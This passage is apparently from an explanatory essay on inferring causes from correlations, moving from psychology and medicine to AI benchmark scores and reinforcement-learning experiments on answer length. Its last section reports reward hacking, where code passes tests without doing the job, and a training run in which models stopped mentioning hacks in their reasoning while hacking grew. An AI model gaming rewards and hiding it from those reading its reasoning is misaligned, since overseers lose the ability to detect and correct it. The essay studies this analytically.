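| 0.48 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Yes |

The middle rows assume that the correlations of 0.72 and 0.48 come entirely from an effect of memory on reasoning. The results count against the strongest versions of the causal hypothesis but not against a substantial effect. They rule out even less than this suggests, because the gain in working memory is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.093 to 0.268, and with a gain of 0.15 the prediction in the second row would fall to 0.11, inside the interval for reasoning.

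Both meta-analyses also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have reliably larger gains in reasoning. This doesn't rule out an effect of memory on reasoning. Rodas and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation gained in memory went with a gain of 0.135 in reasoning, with a standard error of 0.228. The resulting interval, from about −0.31 to 0.58, includes both no effect and an effect of 0.48.

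A null result also covers only the range that the experiment tested, and nobody has doubled people's working memory.

### Effects that cancel

The philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the standard example of effects that cancel out. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein or artery, through their effect on the blood. But pregnancy can also cause thrombosis, and the pills prevent pregnancy. Suppose that half the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, that the pill always works, and that these are the numbers of women out of every 100,000 who develop thrombosis:

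| | Not pregnant | Pregnant | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| With the pill | 30 | – | 30 |

The pill triples the risk for a woman who would not otherwise have become pregnant and reduces it by 40% for one who would, yet a perfect randomised trial with these women would find no difference between the groups. This is a failure of faithfulness in an experiment, and a larger trial wouldn't reveal it.

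Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean bondage*, uses this example to argue that events can depend on one another in many ways, and that philosophers shouldn't look for a single relation to call causation. On average, the pill makes no difference to thrombosis in this population, but it does make a difference for each woman in it. The pill is causally relevant by the definition used for speed and consistency, because some changes to it would alter a woman's risk.

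Researchers could find the hidden effect by running the trial among women who can't become pregnant. The rates would be 30 and 10. To think of this trial, they would have to suspect that pregnancy was one of the routes, but they wouldn't need to know what the pill does to blood. So they could uncover the cancellation with much less than a process model.

Effects could also have cancelled out in the training studies. The effects on reasoning varied among the 33 comparisons more than chance would explain, so training may have improved reasoning in some and worsened it in others. Hagemann and colleagues describe a careful trial in which trained participants got worse on six of eight reasoning measures. Boredom could have hidden a real benefit, though comparison with an equally bored control group should have revealed it.

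### When one ability fails and another survives

Psychologists can't damage people's brains to see what happens, so they study patients whose brains were damaged by accidents or strokes. If a patient can no longer do arithmetic but still reads normally, her case is a *single dissociation*. This doesn't show that the two abilities depend on different things, because arithmetic may just need more of something that both use. Damage that halves the supply of it could ruin arithmetic but leave enough for reading.

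For this reason neuropsychologists value a *double dissociation*, in which another patient can do arithmetic but can't read. A shortage of one shared resource doesn't seem to explain both patients, since reading would have to need less of it than arithmetic in the first patient and more in the second.

But a double dissociation can also arise when the same quantity determines performance on both tasks. Suppose that scores on an easy task and a hard one depend only on a person's mental capacity:

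| Capacity | Easy task (% correct) | Hard task (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 |

Raising capacity from 20 to 50 improves only the easy task, and raising it from 50 to 80 improves only the hard one. If an experimenter used one manipulation in the lower range and another in the upper range, each would affect a different task, and she might infer two processes when there was only one.

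Chance can produce the same pattern in damaged brains. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, present a neural network that uses a single mechanism for its tasks but shows apparent double dissociations. They argue that these are just the extremes of a bell curve. For example, suppose random damage reduces performance on two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 damaged networks, about 23 will lose at least 20 points more on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will do the opposite. A researcher who published only the most striking cases would seem to have found two separate mechanisms.

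Double dissociations can also mislead when a system does have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports the results of systematically damaging a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations usually won't reveal such a system's parts.

In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner worked out which patterns do rule out a single process, and they returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations* (2003). Their solution is closely related to *state-trace analysis*, in which researchers plot scores on one task against scores on another, with one point for each condition. If a single quantity determines both scores, and more of it never lowers either, then a condition that scores higher than another on one task cannot score lower on the other. The conditions in the table are consistent with this rule.

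Suppose a fourth condition gives 70% on the easy task and 30% on the hard one. Both scores are higher than in the condition at capacity 20, but compared with the condition at capacity 50, the easy score is lower and the hard score is higher. No single quantity can produce both differences if each score always moves in one direction as the quantity increases. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a *reversed association*, and Kadlec and van Rooij explain that it is enough to infer at least two processes.

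This method assumes only that each score moves in one direction as an underlying quantity increases, and it doesn't require an account of what the quantities are. In real data, a point may be out of place by chance, so researchers need precise measurements. Finding two quantities also doesn't show that the scores are causally unrelated. In the diffusion model, for example, rate and caution are separate quantities, but each affects both speed and accuracy.

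### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine have a related debate about how to establish that one thing causes another. According to the *Russo–Williamson thesis*, which Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, researchers normally need to establish both that the two are correlated after allowing for possible common causes and that a mechanism linking them can account for the correlation.

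In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) defends the thesis by listing 13 possible explanations of an observed correlation. Besides cause and effect, they include chance, biased measurement and trends over time. Another, which applies directly to speed and consistency, is that the mean and variance of the same distribution will often be correlated for mathematical reasons. Evidence about mechanisms can help rule out such alternatives.

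One of his examples is the International Agency for Research on Cancer's assessment of two large studies that had found a correlation between heavy mobile phone use and certain cancers. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the agency thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation. It concluded that researchers had neither established nor ruled out that phones cause cancer.

The thesis conflicts with the usual practice of evidence-based medicine, which ranks clinical trials well above laboratory evidence about mechanisms. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, contrasts the view that causal conclusions require a known mechanism with the "black box" view that epidemiologists can and should draw them without one. Critics often mention Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that far fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors washed their hands. Nobody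 then knew how handwashing prevented the disease. Defenders can reply that handwashing was sensible even before anyone had established that it worked. Other critics think good evidence of either kind can be enough.

Even if the thesis is right, it doesn't imply that researchers need a process model. Williamson stresses that they must establish that a mechanism exists, not its details, and he says clinical trials can provide evidence for one. A trial with a good control group, repeated with different manipulations, might therefore provide both kinds of evidence. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* extends the thesis to sociology, economics, political science and law, where researchers rarely have anything as exact as the diffusion model.

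The thesis is about establishing that one thing causes another, so it needs some adjustment to apply to claims that one thing does not cause another. If a cause normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism, then showing that either is missing should refute a causal claim. But failing to find a mechanism does not show that there is none, as the case of mobile phones illustrates. To show that no mechanism links a typist's speed to her consistency, a researcher would need to know nearly everything that speed affects, which would take something close to a complete process model.

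Showing that there is no correlation seems easier, since a researcher can change typing speed in several ways and check that consistency stays nearly the same. But Hesslow's pill shows that causal mechanisms can exist even when the average difference is zero, so she would have to look for groups of typists, or ranges of speed, in which opposing effects might not cancel. Some knowledge of how people type would help her choose which to test.

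## What correlated benchmark scores say about AI capabilities

Researchers compare AI systems with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the scores form a positive manifold like the one Spearman found among schoolchildren. A language model that is good at competition mathematics is usually also good at programming and at questions about chemistry. These correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show whether a developer who improves one model's mathematics will also improve its programming.

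### How strong the pattern is

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers no longer report scores on the older ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. All 28 pairwise correlations among them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

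Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer calculated the *first principal component* of these scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation among models. It accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. If five tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, so a share of 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. Even five unrelated tests would give a share of 20%.

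Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar result in a larger sample, with a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Earlier studies differed on the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three to describe the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor among 591 models.

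The strength of the factor may depend on which tests have become standard. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten recent models tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on the usual benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could easily be 0.6, so this is only a hint that less familiar tests would weaken the factor.

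### Has generality declined?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has weakened since. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component on four benchmarks in each:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
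| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, laboratories all began by training bigger models on more data, then started to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer.

The last row provides almost no evidence for this. With four models, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.9 to 0.98, which includes the peak value of 0.90. Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test can't be applied to so few models and describes the apparent second dimension as suggestive.

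He relies more on comparing the two middle periods on all five benchmarks, where the first component fell from 92% to 77%. Each figure comes from seven models. When he shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any connection between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 58% or more about one time in twenty. Both periods therefore clearly had a general factor, but these results don't show that it was weaker in the second.

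Krakauer says that general progress can't explain the drop, because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another. That is true of the later period, which lasted six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen months. By his estimate, scores in competition mathematics were rising by 34 percentage points a year. If later models are better at everything, a longer period will contain a larger spread of general ability and so produce higher correlations.

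The correlation between benchmark scores depends on how much the tested models vary in general ability. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and that each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 10. Any two tests will correlate at 400/500 = 0.8, and the first component of five tests will account for 84% of the variation. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 10 points in the next set of models, the correlation will fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 60%, even though no model has specialised in anything.

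Krakauer also concludes that, beneath the general factor, a gain in one capability comes at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce the average correlation he reports. When he removed the first component from the five sets of scores, seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is then above zero on one test must be below zero on others. For five equally variable tests, the remainders must correlate at −0.25 on average, whether or not any capability limits another. Which pairs are positive and which are negative may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics stayed positively related to graduate-level science, and school mathematics to programming.

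### What the scores have in common

Part of the correlation comes from release dates. Scores on different benchmarks have risen together for years, like sea levels in Venice and the price of bread in Britain. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlated what was left. The average correlation was 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So even among models released at about the same time, those that do better than expected on one test usually do so on the others. Release date stands in for whatever developers improved over those years, including computing power, training data and methods, and does not itself affect scores.

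Another candidate is the size of the model, measured by its number of *parameters*, the adjustable values that training sets. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied it with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed to new entries in March 2025. The leaderboard tested 4,576 models, all of them open for anyone to download, on six benchmarks:

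- BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles
- MMLU-Pro, questions on 14 academic subjects
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MATH, here only the hardest competition problems
- MuSR, problems that take several steps of reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 of BBH's subtasks. The average correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then used each model's size to predict its score on each subtask, subtracted the predictions from the actual scores, and correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

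This shows that size, or something that goes with it, accounts for part of the correlation, but not that the remaining 0.48 comes from something else. Suppose one common cause, such as the overall quality of a model's training, correlates with every subtask at 0.8 and produces the whole average correlation of 0.64. If the number of parameters correlated with that cause at about 0.7, controlling for the number of parameters would leave 0.48. Size would then account for about 31% of the variation in each subtask, near the middle of the range Kearns found (12 to 52%). As with the questionnaire about typing practice, controlling for a poor measure of the common cause leaves a correlation that seems to have a different cause.

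In a standard factor analysis of the scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Kearns takes this factor to have been a stand-in for size, because the two largest factors explained 41% and 36% in a model that lets size influence the capabilities and lets scores level off as capabilities grow. But a version that let scores level off and left size out gave almost the same result, with 41% and 37%. Letting scores level off, rather than including size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns cautions that the model with size doesn't support causal inference, although it treats size as coming before capabilities.

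The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of the common cause behind correlated benchmark scores, because developers can also improve a model by training it on more text or by using better methods. Controlling for training computation would account for the extra text but not the better methods. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, a researcher who controls for parameters or computation will leave much of the common cause in place.

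Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know which tests their customers will look at. Training aimed at those tests could strengthen the general factor if a developer prepares for all the standard benchmarks, which raises every score, or weaken it if the developer prepares for only one. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern of variation across the leaderboard's six benchmarks changed abruptly between models uploaded in 2023 and those uploaded in 2024. It cites earlier research suggesting that training on test-like tasks became more common after November 2023. None of these studies measured how much each developer had prepared for the tests, so they don't show how much of the general factor comes from that preparation.

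### A correlation that changes sign

A benchmark correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared MATH with MuSR on the whole leaderboard and in a selected group of 188 models:

| | Correlation between MATH and MuSR | With size held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |
| 188 selected models | −0.635 | −0.625 |

Scores on competition mathematics and MuSR are positively correlated across the whole leaderboard but negatively correlated among the selected models.

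Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size in their introduction, and size plausibly explains part of it. The whole leaderboard includes many small models that do badly on both tests, which pushes the correlation up. At least 161 of the 188 selected models have 14 billion parameters or more, whereas seven of the eight most popular starting points for models on the leaderboard have 9 billion or fewer. But size cannot be the full explanation, because holding it fixed, as in the second column of the table, reduces the positive correlation without reversing it and hardly changes the negative one. Sha and Zhao later suggest that how the models were selected or trained also contributed.

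Selection alone could produce the negative correlation. If a model becomes well known by excelling at either mathematics or reasoning about stories, the two abilities will be negatively correlated in a sample of well-known models, just as they were among the typing agency's staff. Sha and Zhao describe their 188 models as all those with public scores on each subtask, and say that well-known models are over-represented. Yet Kearns obtained BBH subtask scores for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard, so it is unclear what distinguished the 188 from the rest. Without knowing that, one can't tell whether the negative correlation comes from a real conflict between two kinds of training or only from how the models got into the sample.

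### Reading causes off a leaderboard

Jin and colleagues tried to infer causes from the leaderboard's correlations. Most models on it are modified versions of a few *base models*, which companies such as Meta and Alibaba trained on huge amounts of text and then released. Other developers *fine-tune* a base model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. A strong base model gives all its descendants an advantage on every test, so it is a common cause of their scores. Jin and colleagues controlled for it by analysing each base model's descendants separately.

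Their data covered more than 1,500 models, and the method has four steps:

1. Within each family, find three independent sources of variation in the six benchmark scores. Each source has a recipe, a set of weights for combining the scores.
2. Assume that the sources feed into three capabilities, and that earlier capabilities can affect later ones but not the reverse.
3. Look for an order of the sources that suits every family. If the assumption is right, the recipe for the first source will be the same everywhere, apart from its scale. The recipe for the second will differ between families only in how much of the first it includes, and so on.
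4. Choose the order that comes closest to this, and interpret each capability by the benchmark it most resembles.

Ordinary correlations can't distinguish a causal chain (A affects B, which affects C) from a fork (B affects both A and C). This method can narrow down the causal structure further by also using the shape of the distributions and the differences between model families. Its first step fails if the sources are normally distributed.

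In the resulting chain, general reasoning affected the ability to follow instructions, which in turn affected advanced mathematics. General reasoning resembled the BBH score, and the ability to follow instructions resembled the IFEval score. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a problem and put its answer in the required format before it can score well on MATH.

The capability labelled "instruction-following" also depends on mathematics scores. A model's value for it is 0.93 times its IFEval score plus 0.77 times its MATH score, minus about a quarter of each of its other scores. The "mathematics" capability is almost exactly the MATH score. Of two models with the same IFEval score, the one that is better at mathematics therefore gets a higher value for following instructions. Some of the apparent link between the two capabilities may come from this overlap. Taken literally,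 the fitted model also implies that training which improved only mathematics would lower a model's IFEval score.

Jin and colleagues tested part of the chain by fine-tuning four base models on the instructions from IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4. These are the scores before and after:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
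| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Of the four models, only the two Qwen models improved at mathematics. Jin and colleagues' 2025 blog post of the same title also mentions a gain for Llama-3-8B, but the paper's figures show none. The paper predicts a weaker effect for Llama than for Qwen, but it still predicts one. The estimated weight of following instructions on mathematics in the Llama-3-8B family is 0.27, so a 38-point rise on IFEval should have raised the MATH score by about 10 points. By the same rough calculation, each Qwen model should have gained about 9 points, but they gained 5 and 3.

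Even the gains in the Qwen models have more than one explanation. The new examples may have taught them to present answers in a form that the scoring program accepts, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a higher MATH score may partly reflect this and not better mathematical reasoning. If so, following instructions affects the score but perhaps not the ability that people take it to measure. The models were also trained on the same instructions that IFEval uses, so they may have improved mainly at those, like the teenagers who trained on memory tests.

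The paper also compares base models with versions that developers had tuned more broadly to follow instructions. MATH scores rose much more in this comparison, from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5-14B. But broad tuning can also teach a model mathematics directly, which makes the rise weaker evidence for the chain than it appears. In psychological experiments, an intervention that affects more than its intended target in this way is called "fat-handed".

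The chain depends on several assumptions, which further evidence could test:

| Assumption | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The same three capabilities produce the scores in the same way in every family | Applying the formulas to families that played no part in fitting them |
| Capabilities never affect each other in both directions | Training models on mathematics and checking whether they follow instructions better |
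| Apart from the base model, nothing affects two capabilities at once | Assigning training examples to copies of a base model at random |
| Fine-tuning on IFEval changes only how well a model follows instructions | Using several unrelated sets of instructions and testing on new ones |
| MATH measures mathematical reasoning | Marking the answers again without regard to their format |

Some evidence already counts against the first assumption. Only five of the eight most common base models had families with similar patterns of variation. Jin and colleagues dropped one of these five because the chain fitted best without it, and the formulas worked poorly for some of the base models they left out. When they added two smaller base models, the first capability became a contrast between general reasoning and following instructions. According to the blog post, the link from general reasoning to following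 instructions is therefore sensitive to the choice of base models, while the link from following instructions to mathematics is more robust.

The second assumption rules out mutualism. Even if mathematical ability and instruction following each improved the other, the method would have to place one before the other in the causal order.

The third assumption seems the least likely to hold. Controlling for the base model removes the influence of the original training, but not that of the fine-tuning team. A skilled team with good data will probably produce a model that both follows instructions and solves problems, and a popular set of training examples may include both kinds of task. Either would be a common cause of both abilities within a model family. The method allows for slight departures from independence, and the measured departure was small, but a small departure in a fitted model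 doesn't show that the team's skill had no effect. Jin and colleagues raise a related problem with their estimates of the effects of fine-tuning. Developers may choose Qwen for mathematical projects because they expect it to do well, which would exaggerate its advantage.

### Predicting a score

Whether a benchmark correlation is good evidence depends on what it is used for. Predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others requires no view about causes. If two tests correlate at 0.96, the typical prediction error is 28% of the error from guessing the average every time, compared with 87% if they correlate at 0.5.

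In a hard test of prediction, Kearns took each of the 19 BBH subtasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then learned how these capabilities related to scores on the remaining subtask among the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Scores on other tests predicted much better than size did. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the model that combined size and capabilities, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some predictions were still poor. For a subtask about the order of events, the errors were 25.3, 10.1 and 5.9, respectively.

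The capabilities in such a model needn't be real for its predictions to work. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models from two versions of the leaderboard by a few underlying skills, which it interprets partly through the order in which the researchers arranged the twelve benchmarks. A different order could give the skills different meanings without making the predictions worse.

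Someone who predicts models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on another needs the new models to resemble the old ones. Jin and colleagues hid some of the scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, and predicted them better with data from that family alone than with data from the whole leaderboard. Someone who learned the relation between MATH and MuSR from the whole leaderboard would likewise have made bad predictions about Sha and Zhao's 188 models.

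### Dropping a redundant test

Running thousands of questions through every model is expensive, so a high correlation between two tests might justify dropping one. The best case for this on the leaderboard is BBH and MMLU-Pro, whose scores correlated at 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of the seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao examined separately.

Removing MMLU-Pro and averaging the other five scores kept about 97% of pairs of models in the same order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leading model fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The correlation supports dropping MMLU-Pro for sorting strong models from weak ones, but not for finding the best one. Even with MMLU-Pro included, the overall ranking was a poor guide to particular abilities, since the model in first place ranked 441st at mathematics.

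Two redundant tests can also stop being redundant when developers know which one is still in use. Suppose a customer stops running MMLU-Pro because BBH gives the same ranking, and a developer then trains a model on puzzles like those in BBH. The model's BBH score will rise, but of the two tests, only MMLU-Pro would have shown that its general knowledge had not improved.

### Expecting one improvement to bring another

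Correlated benchmark scores give the least support to the inference that better instruction-following will bring better mathematics, or that a gain in any capability will spread to the rest. This inference also requires the strongest assumptions. It treats a correlation across models as a causal effect within one model, like advising a slow typist to hurry because fast typists make fewer errors.

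Jin and colleagues estimated how fine-tuning changes scores on average, after allowing for the computation that went into the base model. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Average change |
|---|---|
| IFEval | +13.9 |
| MATH | +3.7 |
| MuSR | +1.6 |
| BBH | −0.9 |
| GPQA | −2.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | −4.4 |

All six benchmarks correlate positively with one another across the leaderboard, so someone who relied on the correlations would have expected a large gain on IFEval to bring gains on the other five. Even BBH and MMLU-Pro, which are near-duplicates, can move in opposite directions. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B averaged 64% on BBH, up from 61% for the base model, but 49% on MMLU-Pro, down from 53%.

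These figures don't show that following instructions makes a model worse at science. Fine-tuning might improve instruction following and separately damage scientific ability, for example by overwriting some of what the model had learned. The estimates are also causal only if developers don't choose base models based on the results they expect, and Jin and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish this from a leaderboard.

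The same problem affects tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues ask whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. Suppose that scores on a test of truthfulness correlate at 0.8 with general capability. If a company's new model scores higher on the test, the model may be more honest, or it may only have learned more of the facts that correct answers require. The company could compare it with other models of equal capability, but an imperfect measure of capability would leave part of the correlation in place, and the company could still mistake greater capability for an improvement in safety.

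## Experiments that pull apart correlated behaviours in AI systems

Leaderboards compare models that different developers trained in different ways. A laboratory can run a cleaner comparison because a model, unlike a typist, can be copied exactly. Researchers can train the copies in ways that differ in one respect, and can even change the numbers inside a copy while it answers.

### Longer answers and better answers

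In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to reason by *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. As R1-Zero became more accurate, its answers grew longer. Many researchers took the longer answers as a sign that it was learning to reason more thoroughly, for example by checking its work.

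Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to the training procedure, GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO then adjusts it to increase

(1/G) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/L<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>i,t</sub> A<sub>i</sub>.

Here G is the number of answers and L<sub>i</sub> is the length of answer i in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The ratio w<sub>i,t</sub> is the probability of token t after the adjustment divided by its probability before. A<sub>i</sub>, the *advantage*, is the answer's score minus the average score for that question, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The formula leaves out a limit on how far w can usefully move in one step.

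The term that causes the trouble is 1/L<sub>i</sub>. Suppose that a model answers a question four times, and that two right answers score 1 and two wrong ones score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token in GRPO | Weight without the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 | +1 |
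| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

Both wrong answers should be penalised equally, but GRPO penalises each token of the long one only a tenth as much. Training therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and, for the same reason, shorter answers when they are right.

In this example the two pressures balance, so on average across right and wrong answers, they favour neither longer nor shorter ones. But a model can stop soon after it reaches a sound solution and keep writing when its working has gone wrong. Right answers may then get shorter while wrong ones get longer.

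To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with the original procedure and with a corrected one. Under both, answers grew longer as scores rose. Under the original, they kept growing after scores had begun to rise more slowly, and the correction largely prevented this. It also made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics tests without reducing accuracy. So the arithmetic of the training procedure caused only part of the growth in length.

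The experiment doesn't show exactly how much the length term contributed, because the correction also removed the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It triples the weights if one answer in eight is right, but only doubles them if four in eight are right. Extra weight on hard questions might lengthen answers too. Still, the large change in wrong answers is what we would expect if the length term had an effect.

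Other groups had also seen accuracy and length rise together using PPO, a different procedure whose formula does not divide by the length of the answer. But Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source PPO programs and found that all five divided by it anyway. The replications shared the flaw, just as several ways of speeding up a typist can share a side effect, so they were not the independent confirmation they had seemed to be.

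In this case, analysing the network's training did change how a correlation was interpreted. But the analysis did not require knowing how the network solves an equation.

### Does length matter at all?

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Meituan think the length term does little harm in GRPO, because right and wrong answers have opposite effects that generally balance. They find a bigger problem in a variant called GSPO, which ignores whole answers when their probability has changed too much. With the settings people use in practice, GSPO ignores more wrong answers than right ones. Removing the two wrong answers from the table above leaves only the preference for short right answers.

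The team used each procedure to train a model that handles both images and text, keeping everything else the same. The model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. This is consistent with the earlier study, because the pressures on length can balance overall while wrong answers still get longer.

Answer length also depended on the training questions. Under GSPO, answers got shorter when the team used one set of questions and longer when they added a second set that required more complex reasoning. Anyone who uses length to measure reasoning ability would therefore need to know both the training procedure and the questions.

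Liu, Yin and colleagues then corrected GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. Answers grew longer, and accuracy on a competition test was up to 2.9 percentage points higher in one text model and 6.9 in another. But the correction also changes how much a model learns from each answer, which could improve accuracy on its own, so the result doesn't show that longer answers made the models more accurate.

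Varying answer length on purpose is a more direct test. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models repeatedly, changing how strongly the training favoured short answers. In many cases accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. One model solved 24.7% of the problems on a competition test when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. When trained without a length penalty, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%.

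The decline occurred because the models' attempts became more scattered. Nohara and colleagues had each model attempt every problem many times and looked at its most common answer. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single attempts was falling. For example, suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, and the model gives its most common answer in 90% of attempts. If we ignore lucky successes on the other problems, 54% of its attempts are right. If longer reasoning raises the first figure to 70% but lowers the second to 70%, only 49% of attempts are right.

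So whether longer answers help depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks once would prefer the shorter answers, while someone who asks fifty times and takes the most common answer would prefer the longer ones.

These experiments are good evidence that length, or something that changes with it, affects accuracy. In one of the models, three different methods of favouring short answers gave much the same pattern, so a side effect of any single method is a less likely explanation. The poor results at the shortest lengths are harder to interpret, because a strong penalty on length competes with the reward for right answers and might lower accuracy even if brevity did no harm.

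### Traits that come along with success

Researchers also treated particular phrases as signs of reasoning. R1-Zero often wrote "wait" or "aha" and went back over its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same phrases in the model DeepSeek had started from, although some people had thought R1-Zero discovered this habit during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than that model did, but answers with such reflections weren't necessarily more accurate.

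A phrase can become more common during training without contributing anything. Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem and at first uses each half the time:

| | Right answers | Answers containing "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 90% |
| Method B | 40% | 20% |
| Before training (half A, half B) | 60% | 55% |
| After training (90% A, 10% B) | 76% | 83% |

Training makes method A more common because it succeeds more often, and the word "wait" becomes more common because it accompanies that method. Accuracy and use of the word therefore rise together, even though deleting the word from every answer might not change accuracy.

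Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework that describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This is useful because a developer who wants to remove a trait needs to know whether the training rewards it directly or rewards something else that produces it.

### Training the sign instead of the behaviour

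Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such shortcuts often appear in this written reasoning, so developers can look for them by reading it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on what happens when training acts directly on this written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

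If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

On these assumptions, the problem had grown by a quarter and the number of unmentioned hacks had quadrupled, but counting the words would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

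At the start, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, so the mentions were a good sign of hacking. The two were correlated because working out a hack led the model both to mention it and to use it. The training acted directly on the mentions, so it could reduce them without reducing the hacking, just as smashing a barometer doesn't prevent a storm.

In a similar Google run without access to the model's reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about equally common throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made these words less common, but weaker evidence that it increased the hacking, because hacking can grow in any training run where hacks earn a high score.

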